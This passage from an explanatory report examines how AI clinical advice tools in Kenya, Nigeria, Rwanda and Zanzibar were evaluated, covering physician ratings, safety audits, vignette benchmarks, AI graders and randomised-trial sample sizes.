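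The people who ran the study also had an interest in its result. Penda built the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, selected the 108 physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Ten of the 18 authors were from Penda and seven from OpenAI. The team published its analysis code but could not release the patient data for privacy reasons. Blinding protects the ratings from this conflict of interest better than it protects earlier choices, such as what counts as an error.

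### Two safety checks of the first version

The ratings compare whole visits, but a clinic also needs to know how often the advice itself is dangerous. Two checks of AI Consult's first version produced very different estimates of this.

Soon after the launch, Penda's own quality team audited 100 randomly chosen visits. It scored each piece of advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One record had too little detail to assess. Of the other 99, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. The team found no unsafe advice.

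Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, examined the same version in use from July to September 2024. Thirty Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which an officer had asked for the fullest type of feedback. They found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%) and rated the concern as major in 37 and minor in 78.

If the true rate were 7.8%, the probability of finding nothing harmful in 99 visits would be 0.922⁹⁹, or about 3 in 10,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the audit finding no harm, and the two checks must have differed in what they counted, which visits they covered or who did the judging.

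Different definitions could explain much of the gap. If the audit had in effect counted only what the later reviewers called major concerns, which they found in 2.5% of visits, it would have had about an 8% chance of finding none. The audit's written definition was broader and included unnecessary tests and inappropriate diagnoses. But each piece of advice received a single score for both usefulness and harm, so several good suggestions could have outweighed one bad one. The later reviewers judged harm separately.

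That separate question seems to have mattered. The reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses at least mostly followed local guidelines. Only 14 did not, so at least 101 of the 115 responses with harmful advice were among the 1,455. A response several paragraphs long can be mostly right and still recommend the wrong drug.

The visits also differed, because the audit took place in the tool's early months, while the review covered a later period and only the longest type of response, which has more room for a mistake.

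Reviewers also differed in how often they raised major concerns. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 after reading at most 120 records, a rate of at least 8%, compared with about 2% for everyone else. That reviewer may have been too strict, had harder cases, or noticed problems that colleagues missed. Telling these explanations apart would require a second reading of all the visits, but a second reviewer read only a random 10%.

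Penda's auditors were judging their own organisation's product, which may have made them lenient. The later review was more independent, but Penda recruited the 30 physicians, and two Penda staff were among the four people who set the model answers for the physicians' training.

Even if the audit was right that none of its 99 cases were harmful, the true rate of harm could still be about 3%, by the rule of three (3/*n*). Officers used the tool in 36,670 consultations during the three months of the later review, so a 3% rate would mean harm in about 1,100 of them.

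The review also found that harmful recommendations from the tool appeared in the final notes of 67 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. The officers' first drafts contained a safety concern in 547 visits, and the tool's advice led them to reduce the risk in 118 of these. According to the paper's abstract, the risk was fully mitigated in all 118, but in the detailed results it was fully mitigated in 67 and partly in 51.

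Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were more likely to follow harmful advice (67 of 115 cases, or 58%) than beneficial advice (22%). This comparison is probably unfair to the officers. When the researchers re-examined the major concerns, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. The mistake would then be in the final note even if the officer never read the advice. Failing to catch such an error is a real weakness in the tool, but the tool didn't cause the error.

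Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the 115 visits and found no patient injured by the advice, but Penda's follow-up was patchy and could have missed some injuries. In the randomised trial of the second version at Penda, a panel working for Agweyu and colleagues rated 42 of 1,000 responses behind red alerts (4.2%) as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That is lower than 7.8%, but the tool, the visits and the scale were all different.

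### Judges who examined the patient

An evaluator can avoid relying on the officer's notes by having a physician examine the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, did this with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

Each patient first saw a community health extension worker, who has a three-year diploma. The health worker wrote a care plan, submitted it to a language model, read the feedback and wrote a second plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient from scratch, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient according to it. Research staff then offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. By the next day the physician had usually seen the results and rated both of the health worker's plans, without being told which one had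 involved AI.

This design compares two plans for the same patient, so differences between patients can't distort the result. It is also ethically easier than testing the tool on real treatment, because a bad suggestion can't hurt anyone. However, it doesn't show how patients would have fared under either plan, and health workers may behave differently when their plans have no consequences.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33% in response to the tool's advice, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. The tool would have seemed successful in an evaluation based on users' opinions or on how often they took the advice.

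The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement. A software fault initially caused them to always see the unassisted plan first, so the main analysis uses only the 450 patients rated after the fault was fixed. Without AI, 64% of the plans were not fully appropriate, and with it the share was 0.9 percentage points lower. Allowing for chance, the true change could be anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about two. The AI-assisted plans left out needed medicines (down 2.5 points from 38%) and care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%) slightly less often. They missed just as many diagnoses and included more tests the physicians considered useless.

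When the physicians were willing to guess which plan had involved AI, they were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They tended to prefer the plan they believed was AI-assisted, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

The laboratory tests gave a second answer that did not depend on anyone's opinion. The table shows how many patients with and without the condition would have been tested under each plan.

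| | Health worker alone | Health worker with AI | Physician at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria: 15 with it | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria: 560 without it | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary tract infection: 15 with it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary tract infection: 339 without it | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia: 49 with it | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia: 400 without it | 37 | 60 | 16 |

With AI, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for urinary infection and anaemia. They found one more case of each of those two conditions and one fewer of malaria. In the malaria case, the tool had rightly advised the health worker to confirm a positive rapid test before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

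These results are better evidence about unnecessary tests than about missed cases, because only 15 patients had malaria and 15 had a urinary infection. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon. The laboratory standard was also incomplete, because the study counted patients without symptoms as healthy without testing them and left out some patients with symptoms who refused a test. The tool did not affect who was tested, unlike in the X-ray programmes that tested only flagged patients.

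The last column shows that the physicians were also an imperfect standard. On their own judgement, they would have tested only 4 of the 49 people with anaemia. They had the laboratory results when they rated the plans, which corrects the problem for these three conditions. For everything else, the ratings depended on what the physicians had noticed.

### Two sets of physicians, two verdicts

The third standard in Kano was closer to the one at Penda. Three physicians from a university and a teaching hospital, with postgraduate training in family medicine, reviewed the records of 59 patients, with two physicians per patient. They also had the treating physician's note and the laboratory results but never met the patients. Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the treating physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

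| For the same 59 patients | Treating physicians: without AI | Treating physicians: with AI | Academic reviewers: without AI | Academic reviewers: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan not fully appropriate | 93% | 90% | 63% | 48% |
| Risk of short-term harm | 91% | 86% | 50% | 38% |
| Risk of long-term harm | 47% | 41% | 20% | 12% |
| Judged the less harmful of the two plans | 41% | 34% | 13% | 38% |

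The academic reviewers clearly preferred the plans made with AI, but the treating physicians' ratings showed no differences larger than chance could explain. Agreement between the treating physician and each of the two academic reviewers on whether a plan risked short-term harm was barely better than chance (kappa 0.06 and 0.03). Agreement on long-term harm was higher, with a kappa of about 0.3.

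The treating physicians rated so many of these plans as inappropriate because the researchers chose the 59 patients largely for having a plan that those physicians had rated badly. This selection doesn't explain why only the academic reviewers saw a benefit from AI. If anything, choosing patients whose unassisted plans had scored badly should have made the AI-assisted plans look better in the treating physicians' ratings.

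Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. Health workers changed their plans for these patients when they used the AI, and the academic reviewers gave much more credit for the changes. Oddly, the researchers had told the tool that high blood pressure was a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition.

Either group could be right about blood pressure. Untreated high blood pressure can cause strokes and heart disease years later, and the academic reviewers, who had more training, may have weighed that risk better. The treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore knee would take a daily pill for life. The laboratory tests can't settle the question because they did not cover blood pressure. Following the patients long enough to see who stayed on treatment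 would help.

To test whether better information would have improved the advice, the researchers also gave the model the treating physician's description of each patient in place of the health worker's. Its suggestions about laboratory tests then came somewhat closer to the physician's choices, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. Incomplete notes were therefore part of the problem, but probably not most of it.

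The Kano results make it more likely that the ratings at Penda overstate the benefit to patients, but they don't prove it. In Kano, physicians who read records saw an improvement that physicians who examined the patients did not. But the Kano tool was a prototype with different instructions, and the health workers had less training than clinical officers. Each used it for only 25 to 40 patients, without the coaching that Penda provided, and Penda's own results were weak before the coaching began. A fair test of the Penda ratings would need physicians to examine patients there.

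Such a test could use a sample of visits. Penda sees about 1,000 patients a day, so re-examining a random one in fifty would mean 20 examinations, or about five hours' work for one physician at 15 minutes each. Other physicians could rate the notes from the same visits, which would show how often a rater who saw only the note disagreed with the physician who examined the patient.

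## Written test cases and AI graders

Re-examining even a few patients a day requires a physician, and many clinics have none to spare. An evaluator can instead write a set of patient cases once, decide the correct answers in advance, and test every new tool on them. If the tool's answers need grading, an AI model can do it. Both methods cost far less than having a specialist examine patients in person.

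### Cases from four countries

A vignette is a short written description of a patient, followed by a question. Many of the best-known vignette sets come from US medical licensing exams, so several groups have written African ones.

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,275 questions in English, collected from 621 people in 16 African countries. Medical-school experts supplied 3,910 multiple-choice questions with answers, and the researchers tested 30 language models on them. GPT-4o scored highest, at 79%. Most models with fewer than ten billion parameters, which are small enough to run without an internet connection, scored between 40% and 60%.

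GPT-4o scored about nine points lower on the African questions than on the US ones. The models may be weaker on medicine in Africa, they may have been trained on the US questions, or the African questions may be harder. Giving both exams to the same doctors would help distinguish these explanations. The African questions are now public too, so later models may have been trained on them.

In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected test cases from 101 Rwandan community health workers, the kind of people who would use such a tool. They trained the workers to describe typical patients and end with a question. The workers recorded 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda, and local nurses accepted 5,609. Junior doctors, senior nurses and five language models answered them. Six senior Rwandan doctors then scored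 the answers to a random sample from 1 to 5 on 11 items, including accuracy, omissions and risk of harm. Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and GPT-4o 4.48 on the 506 questions in the final analysis. Gemini-2 scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the junior doctors.

The junior doctors scored well for leaving out irrelevant material (4.02) but poorly for including important information (3.38). Rutunda and colleagues think the scorers favoured the models' longer, more orderly answers. A health worker treating a sick child might prefer a shorter answer.

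Nurses wrote the Kenyan vignettes, and physicians listed the key facts that a good answer to each should contain. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) used 312 of the vignettes to test a phone app for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. An AI model counted the key facts in the answers. The app's answers contained 28% of them, and those of a model about 100 times larger contained up to 55%.

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) used a computer program to generate 200 imaginary patients with fever from statistics on 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres in Nigeria. For each patient, a model had to choose whether to refer them at once, refer them the same day, or treat them at the clinic. The best of six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the answer key on 67.5% of cases.

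All six models scored 100% on the study's safety measure, the share of the 100 emergencies that a model did not say to treat at the clinic. Two of the six almost never replied in a form that the scoring program could read. One of them got two of the 200 cases right, and the other got one. An unreadable reply counted as safe because it did not contain the words "treat here". The researchers also capped every reply at 150 tokens (word fragments), which may have cut those two models off before they gave an answer.

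*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) ran three models on the same cases and counted more kinds of error. The last column shows a rule that refers everyone immediately.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Always "refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred at once (of 100) | 100 | 100 | 23 | 100 |
| Same-day cases referred the same day (of 60) | 5 | 5 | 31 | 0 |
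| Same-day cases kept at the clinic (of 60) | 4 | 21 | 29 | 0 |
| Mild cases treated at the clinic (of 40) | 21 | 31 | 38 | 0 |
| Agreement with the answer key | 63% | 68% | 46% | 50% |

Llama 3.1 8B still scored 100% on the old safety measure, although it put 77 of the 100 emergencies in the slower queue. Some of those fictional patients had bacterial meningitis, which can kill within hours. The rule that refers everyone was more accurate than this model.

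The best column depends on how much harm each error does. A district can refer too many people if it has spare hospital beds, but not if its hospital is full. Gabriel and Olawuyi tried three sets of error weights, and a different option came out best each time, including the rule that refers everyone. Their idea is sound, but their totals need checking. Applying their published weights for the middle scenario to the counts above gives Claude the lowest weighted error, at under 0.9 per patient. The paper puts Llama 3.3 70B first, at 1.86.

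The answer key is a bigger problem. One author set all 200 answers from published guidelines, and no physician checked them. That author founded Iyawo, a company whose triage product runs on Claude. Claude and Llama 3.3 70B each disagreed with the key on 55 of the 60 same-day cases. Independent clinicians would need to determine whether both models are poor at recognising moderate urgency or the key is wrong about it.

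Test cases can also be too similar to the training data. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe an offline diagnostic assistant from Uganda that put the right diagnosis first in eight of ten test cases (80%). With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. The test cases also came from the same 50 templates as most of the training data, so the assistant had in effect trained on them. The researchers acknowledge both limitations.

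### What a written case leaves out

A vignette tests what a tool does with clinical details, but it can't show whether anyone would have collected them. For example, when a mother says her child is vomiting, the clinical officer has to think to ask whether the child has passed urine today, because a dry nappy suggests dehydration. A vignette would already include the answer. At Penda, officers' notes often lacked key details of the history.

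The Rwandan questions were closer to real speech, but they had also been cleaned up. The nurses rejected 1,534 of them, about one in five, for reasons that included inaudible recordings and too little information for a sound answer. A working tool would receive those questions too, so excluding them has much the same effect as leaving out the unreadable retinal photographs. Linguists also corrected the transcripts and translations before they were given to any model, changing 79% of the first 2,784 machine translations. When four of the models worked directly in Kinyarwanda, their scores fell by only 0.15 points on average. A fifth, Meditron, produced nothing usable and was left out of that comparison.

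Vignettes also tend to come with test results. One sample question in AfriMed-QA offers four possible diagnoses for a woman with months of muscle weakness, a positive HIV test and a raised level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that damaged muscle releases. Many small clinics can't measure creatine kinase, so the officer there has to decide whether to send her somewhere that can, a decision the question doesn't test.

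Finally, a good answer helps only if somebody acts on it. During the Penda study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the software had repeatedly advised giving oxygen and rechecking the infant's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, which were unreliable in those early weeks. A grader given only the case and the software's reply would probably have rated the reply highly.

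Written cases are still a cheap way to reject a bad tool. A model that puts a meningitis case in the non-urgent queue on a written test is unlikely to do better in a busy clinic. Evaluators can also compare versions easily, because running the same 200 cases on a new model takes an afternoon. GPT-4o and the other models in the African and Rwandan studies have since been superseded, so their scores are out of date, but the cases can still be used to test newer models. A health service that writes its own cases should keep some of them private so that developers can't train on them.

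### AI models marking the Penda visits

Having people score free-text answers and visit records is expensive. Senior doctors in the Rwandan study received $9.17 for each answer they scored. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and Rutunda and colleagues calculate that checking one question per worker per working day would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price.

Korom and colleagues tested a cheaper way to rate Penda's visits, half of which were handled by clinical officers who had an AI assistant. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as the physicians who had rated the visits. The kappa columns show how well two raters agreed on whether a visit contained an error.

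| | Cut in errors: physicians | Cut in errors: GPT-4.1 | Cut in errors: o3 | Kappa: two physicians | Kappa: GPT-4.1 and a physician | Kappa: o3 and a physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 47% | 46% | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 10% | 14% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

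Both models agreed with the physicians on history, diagnosis and treatment errors at least as well as the physicians agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than this on the choice of tests. But treatment errors fell much more in both models' ratings than in the physicians'.

A model can agree with a physician better than another physician does just by being more consistent than the physicians are, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The imaginary physicians in the previous section had a kappa of about 0.22 with each other. A grader that was always right would still reach only about 0.47 with one of them, because the physician would go on making mistakes.

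The models' greater consistency could also explain why their grades showed a larger reduction in errors than the physicians' did, since random grading mistakes shrink the measured benefit. If that is the only reason for the difference, the models' estimate of 19% to 22% is closer to the truth than the physicians' 13%.

The less favorable explanation is that the graders and the tool judge records by similar standards. Penda's assistant runs on GPT-4o, and each red alert pushes the officer to change the record until GPT-4o stops flagging it. GPT-4.1 and o3 are also OpenAI models and may share GPT-4o's errors. If GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both wrongly preferred one drug for a common infection, an officer who followed the assistant's advice would lose marks with a physician but gain them with GPT-4.1.

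Korom and colleagues raise this possibility, calling it Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim at it. OpenAI's models also graded a tool built on an OpenAI model, in a study that OpenAI funded. That is a reason to want a grader from outside OpenAI, even if nobody did anything wrong.

The results don't settle which explanation is right. The models' grades showed the largest reduction in history errors, the kind an officer can most easily reduce by typing more, which fits the idea of shared preferences. A grader from another company might share fewer of GPT-4o's mistakes, but it would read the same notes and might favor long ones just as much.

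Part of the gap may have little to do with the graders. The AI models could grade every visit, so the margin around GPT-4.1's treatment figure is narrow, at 19% to 24%. But only 106 officers took part, and visits by the same officer tend to be similar. One of the two statistical models that account for this lowers GPT-4.1's figure from 22% to 13%, with a margin of 5% to 20%, while the other lowers it only to 20%. The same adjustments barely change the physicians' figure.

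### A tool that only AI has marked

The Penda team knows about the gap because physicians rated thousands of the same visits, but no clinician has reviewed the answers from MAM-AI, the Zanzibar app. The app runs offline on an Android device, looks up passages in 87 guideline documents and writes an answer with Gemma 4, a small Google model. Funding delays stopped a planned field study with nurse-midwives. AI graders gave all the app's quality and safety scores.

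Ren chose the main grader carefully. HealthBench, an OpenAI collection of health conversations, includes physicians' judgements on whether an answer meets a given criterion. Ren tested five candidate graders on 6,853 of these. The table shows three of the candidates and a fake grader that always answers "met".

| Grader | Agreement with physicians overall | Where physicians said "met" | Where physicians said "not met" |
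|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 89% | 96% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-120b (chosen) | 82% | 84% | 68% |
| gpt-5 | 72% | 70% | 82% |

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement with the physicians, but it passed more than half of what they failed. Most answers met most criteria, so a grader could agree with the physicians often and still miss many failures, just as software can score 99% on a village screening day by clearing everyone. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b for its balance, though it also passed about a third of what the physicians failed.

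This check used physicians' judgments of other models' answers to other questions. In the Kenyan cases, the grader also had to decide whether advice was dangerous. This was its most important task, but nobody compared its decisions with a physician's.

Ren used the test results to choose between two small models, Gemma 3n and Gemma 4, which was the main design choice. Gemma 3n gave more helpful answers, but the grader marked 30 of them as dangerous across three versions of the instructions. Ren had a second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, re-check those 30, and it upheld about 21. One answer gave a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. The grader marked only one Gemma 4 answer as dangerous, and Claude judged it to be correct first aid for a choking child. Ren therefore chose Gemma 4. It had been telling nurses to "see a doctor" in a third of cases, so Ren rewrote its instructions.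 That share fell to 3%, and the share of key facts that its answers included rose from 14% to 28%, but potentially harmful answers also rose, from 13% to 16%.

The finding that Gemma 4 gave no truly dangerous answers is weaker than it looks because Claude re-read only the answers that the first grader had flagged. Any dangerous answer that the first grader passed would not have been counted. This is another case of partial verification, with an AI model in place of the sputum test. Even if the first grader missed nothing, finding no dangerous answers in 312 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. Ren acknowledges lacking the clinical expertise to confirm the verdicts and calls the app a research prototype.

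### Correcting an AI grader with a few physicians

Korom and colleagues suggest that AI models could rate visits in bulk once physicians have checked a subset. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, also uses the subset to correct the estimate calculated from the AI ratings.

Suppose an AI model marks 10,000 visit records and finds errors in 30% of them. Physicians mark a random 500 of the same records.

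| | Physician finds an error | Physician finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model finds an error | 90 | 50 | 140 (28%) |
| AI model finds none | 20 | 340 | 360 |
| Total | 110 (22%) | 390 | 500 |

On these 500 records the AI model's rate was six points too high by the physicians' standard. The method assumes that it is about six points too high everywhere:

estimate = AI rate on all records + (physician rate − AI rate on the sample) = 30% + (22% − 28%) = 24%

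The physicians' ratings alone would have given 22%. The estimate is two points higher because the AI model found fewer errors in the sample than in the full set, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly better records.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the 70 records (14%) on which the two disagree. The variance of the gap between them is 0.14 − 0.06², or 0.1364. The AI model's own rate adds a little more, 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, spread over 10,000 records:

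margin = 1.96 × √(0.1364/500 + 0.21/10,000) = 3.4 points

With the physicians' ratings alone, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78/500), or 3.6 percentage points. Adding all 10,000 AI ratings narrows it by about 0.2 points, as much as another 84 physician ratings would.

The gain depends on how often the AI model and the physicians disagree. If they disagreed on 6% of the records, the margin would be 2.3 points. If they disagreed on more than about 16%, the correction would give a wider margin than ignoring the AI model. At Penda, GPT-4.1 and a physician had a kappa of about 0.28 for diagnosis, which means they disagreed on roughly three records in ten. That rate of disagreement would widen the margin in this example to about 5 points.

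A refinement avoids most of this problem by giving the AI ratings less weight when they correlate less strongly with the physicians' ratings. The best weight here is about 0.56, so the estimate becomes 22% + 0.56 × (30% − 28%), or 23.1%, with a margin of 2.8 points.

The 500 records have to be a random sample, for the same reasons as with sputum tests. Comparing clinicians with and without a tool requires a random sample from each group. Suppose the AI model overstates errors by eight points in ordinary notes and by four in notes that another AI model helped improve. Using the same correction for both groups would overstate the tool's benefit by four points, and correcting each group separately would remove that bias. At the Rwandan price, 500 physician ratings in each group would cost about $9,200, compared with about $183,000 for 10,000 in each.

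Prediction-powered inference corrects the AI model towards the physicians' opinion, which may be wrong. In the previous section's example, the tool cut real errors from 30 to 20 per 100 visits, but the method would converge on the physicians' figures of 31.4 and 26.6. If the physicians read only the notes, the method gives a more precise estimate of their opinion of the notes.

Ren's study contains an extreme case of correcting an AI grader's results against a poor standard. The grader checked whether 2,989 answers from each model kept to the guideline passages the model had received. After a second AI model removed false alarms, about 1% of the largest model's answers were judged unfaithful. To allow for missed failures, Ren had gpt-5 re-read 50 of the answers the grader had passed and scaled up the result, which raised the figure to 96%. Ren's explanation is that gpt-5 counted sound medical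 detail as a failure whenever the three passages didn't mention it, and the largest model wrote the longest answers. The sample was small, but a larger one would have given much the same wrong figure.

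## Randomised trials that follow patients

Unlike the methods described so far, a randomised trial can show whether a tool helps without needing even an imperfect reference answer for each patient.

Suppose 2,000 people with a cough come to a group of clinics, and a coin toss decides whether each sees a clinician who has an AI tool. About 50 people in each half have TB, but nobody knows which ones. Six months later, 70 people in the half without AI have died or are still coughing, compared with 40 in the half with it. Because the split was random, each half should contain roughly the same mix of TB, asthma and passing colds. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred trials, so the tool is the likely cause.

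The evaluator still doesn't know how many TB cases the tool missed, or whether any single piece of advice was right. The trial also works only if staff can find the patients again and enough of them have poor outcomes to reveal a difference between the trial groups.

### The trial at Penda

Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial of this kind at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. It tested the second version of AI Consult and was separate from the earlier Penda study in which physicians rated visit records. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no part in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

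The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the AI and 51 without it, and 9,691 patients took part. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who learned something from the AI would still know it when treating a later patient without the AI.

Research assistants phoned every patient on days 3 and 14, without knowing which group the patient's officer was in. If a call revealed a possible treatment failure, two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six independently decided whether it counted as one and whether it was related to the original complaint. If they still disagreed after discussion, a third physician decided. The physicians read summaries that did not identify the officer's group, and they did not see the AI's advice.

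Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the AI and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for clinic and officer, where a value below 1 means the event was less common with AI.

| | Odds ratio, AI against no AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
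| Diagnosis rated appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Notes rated comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |

The last three rows are the panel's ratings of 2,000 visit records, and all three clearly favour the AI. The first two rows cover patient outcomes, and both ranges include 1, so the AI may have made no difference.

Officers' decisions also changed less than one would expect from the ratings. Among patients with a temperature of 38°C or more, 79% received antibiotics without AI and 76% with it. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 5.5% of eligible adults without AI and 4.7% with it. Chance could explain both differences. Officers often didn't take the advice, which may be one reason the changes were small. In 1,000 visits with a red alert, they followed it fully in 195 and partly in 573. Spending on antibiotics did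 fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents the AI cost.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with AI than without it, yet the adjusted odds ratio favours the AI, probably because the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. The trial's statistician balanced the officers across the network, but apparently not within each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24.

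If failures were more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with AI, the raw totals would make the AI look worse than it was. These invented figures for two clinics show how.

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

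The AI cuts the failure rate by a quarter at each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with AI because most patients in the AI group came from the clinic with sicker people.

The adjusted analysis is the better guide because it largely compares officers who work in the same clinic and stops a few officers with very many patients from dominating the result. However, the paper's tables list patients by clinic but not failures, so a reader can't check how much of the reversal comes from this imbalance. The comparison within clinics also depends on few officers, since the 103 officers were spread across 16 clinics, or about six per clinic.

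Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker support than it sounds. At a failure rate of 2%, the expected number of failures among the 24 patients without AI at Kawangware would be only about 0.5. Because the numbers are so small, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics, so the 14 estimates are not separate confirmations. Randomising officers separately within each clinic would have avoided much of this problem.

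### What counted as a treatment failure

A patient counted as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, they returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event. Safety events included deaths, missed diagnoses, late referrals and inappropriate prescriptions. Only 31 patients in the trial were hospitalised or died, so at least 165 of the 196 failures were less severe.

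Judging that a diagnosis was missed requires knowing the correct one. The panel decided this from summaries of the phone calls and later events, so this part of the outcome is still expert opinion, as it was when physicians rated visit records. Randomisation and blinding help because mistakes that are equally common in both groups don't create a false difference.

The panel reviewed only the events that came to light during follow-up, so it could reject false failures but couldn't find those that follow-up had missed. If the Kenyan man with the three-week cough tells the caller on day 14 that he is still coughing and has not gone back to the clinic, he might not count as a failure, even if he has TB.

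Fourteen days of follow-up can also be too short to reveal a missed diagnosis. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted the officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a defect that a specialist later confirmed. She said she would have sent him home without the alert. His cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, so the trial would have recorded a success.

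The definition can also count good care as failure. When an alert reminds an officer to tell a mother to come back if her child's fever persists, and she comes back, her visit may count against the AI.

### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed in each group depends on the failure rate without the tool (p₁) and the rate with it (p₂):

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

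With the constant 7.84, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

Agweyu and colleagues also multiplied the sample size by 1.5 because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one officer provide less information than 90 patients of 90 officers. They then added enough patients to cover a 10% loss to follow-up. They planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, for which the formula gives about 7,700 patients in total, and they aimed for 9,000.

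Halving treatment failures was an ambitious target for a tool that only gives advice. A fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would still spare one failing patient in five. For that:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300 in each group

Multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 0.9 and doubling gives about 58,000 patients. The table shows other cases worked out the same way.

| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Rate with it | Patients needed |
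|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, as planned | 2.0% | 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure, smaller benefit | 2.0% | 1.6% | 58,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | 182,000 |
| Treatment failure among high-risk patients | 10% | 8% | 10,700 |

The 58,000 patients would also require about 640 officers, at 90 patients each. Keeping the same 103 officers and enrolling patients for longer would not work, because each extra patient of the same officer adds less information. Under the trial's assumptions, fewer than about 98 officers in each group would not be enough, however many patients were enrolled.

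The adjusted result suggests that the AI cut failures by about five per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. If the true effect is five fewer, a trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Headlines claiming "no benefit" over standard care, such as the one on Pkhakadze (2026) in *Takeaway*, therefore go beyond the data. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

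The trial also does not rule out a rare harm. The abstract calls the AI "safe", and the panel did not attribute any of the 33 serious events to it, but the estimated range for hospitalisation or death includes almost a doubling of the odds. The discussion section says more cautiously that the lack of an observed difference is not evidence that the two kinds of care are equally safe.

Two outside academics calculated for PATH that the trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in hospitalisations and deaths. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, later told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The team decided not to extend the trial.

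### Sick children in Tanzania

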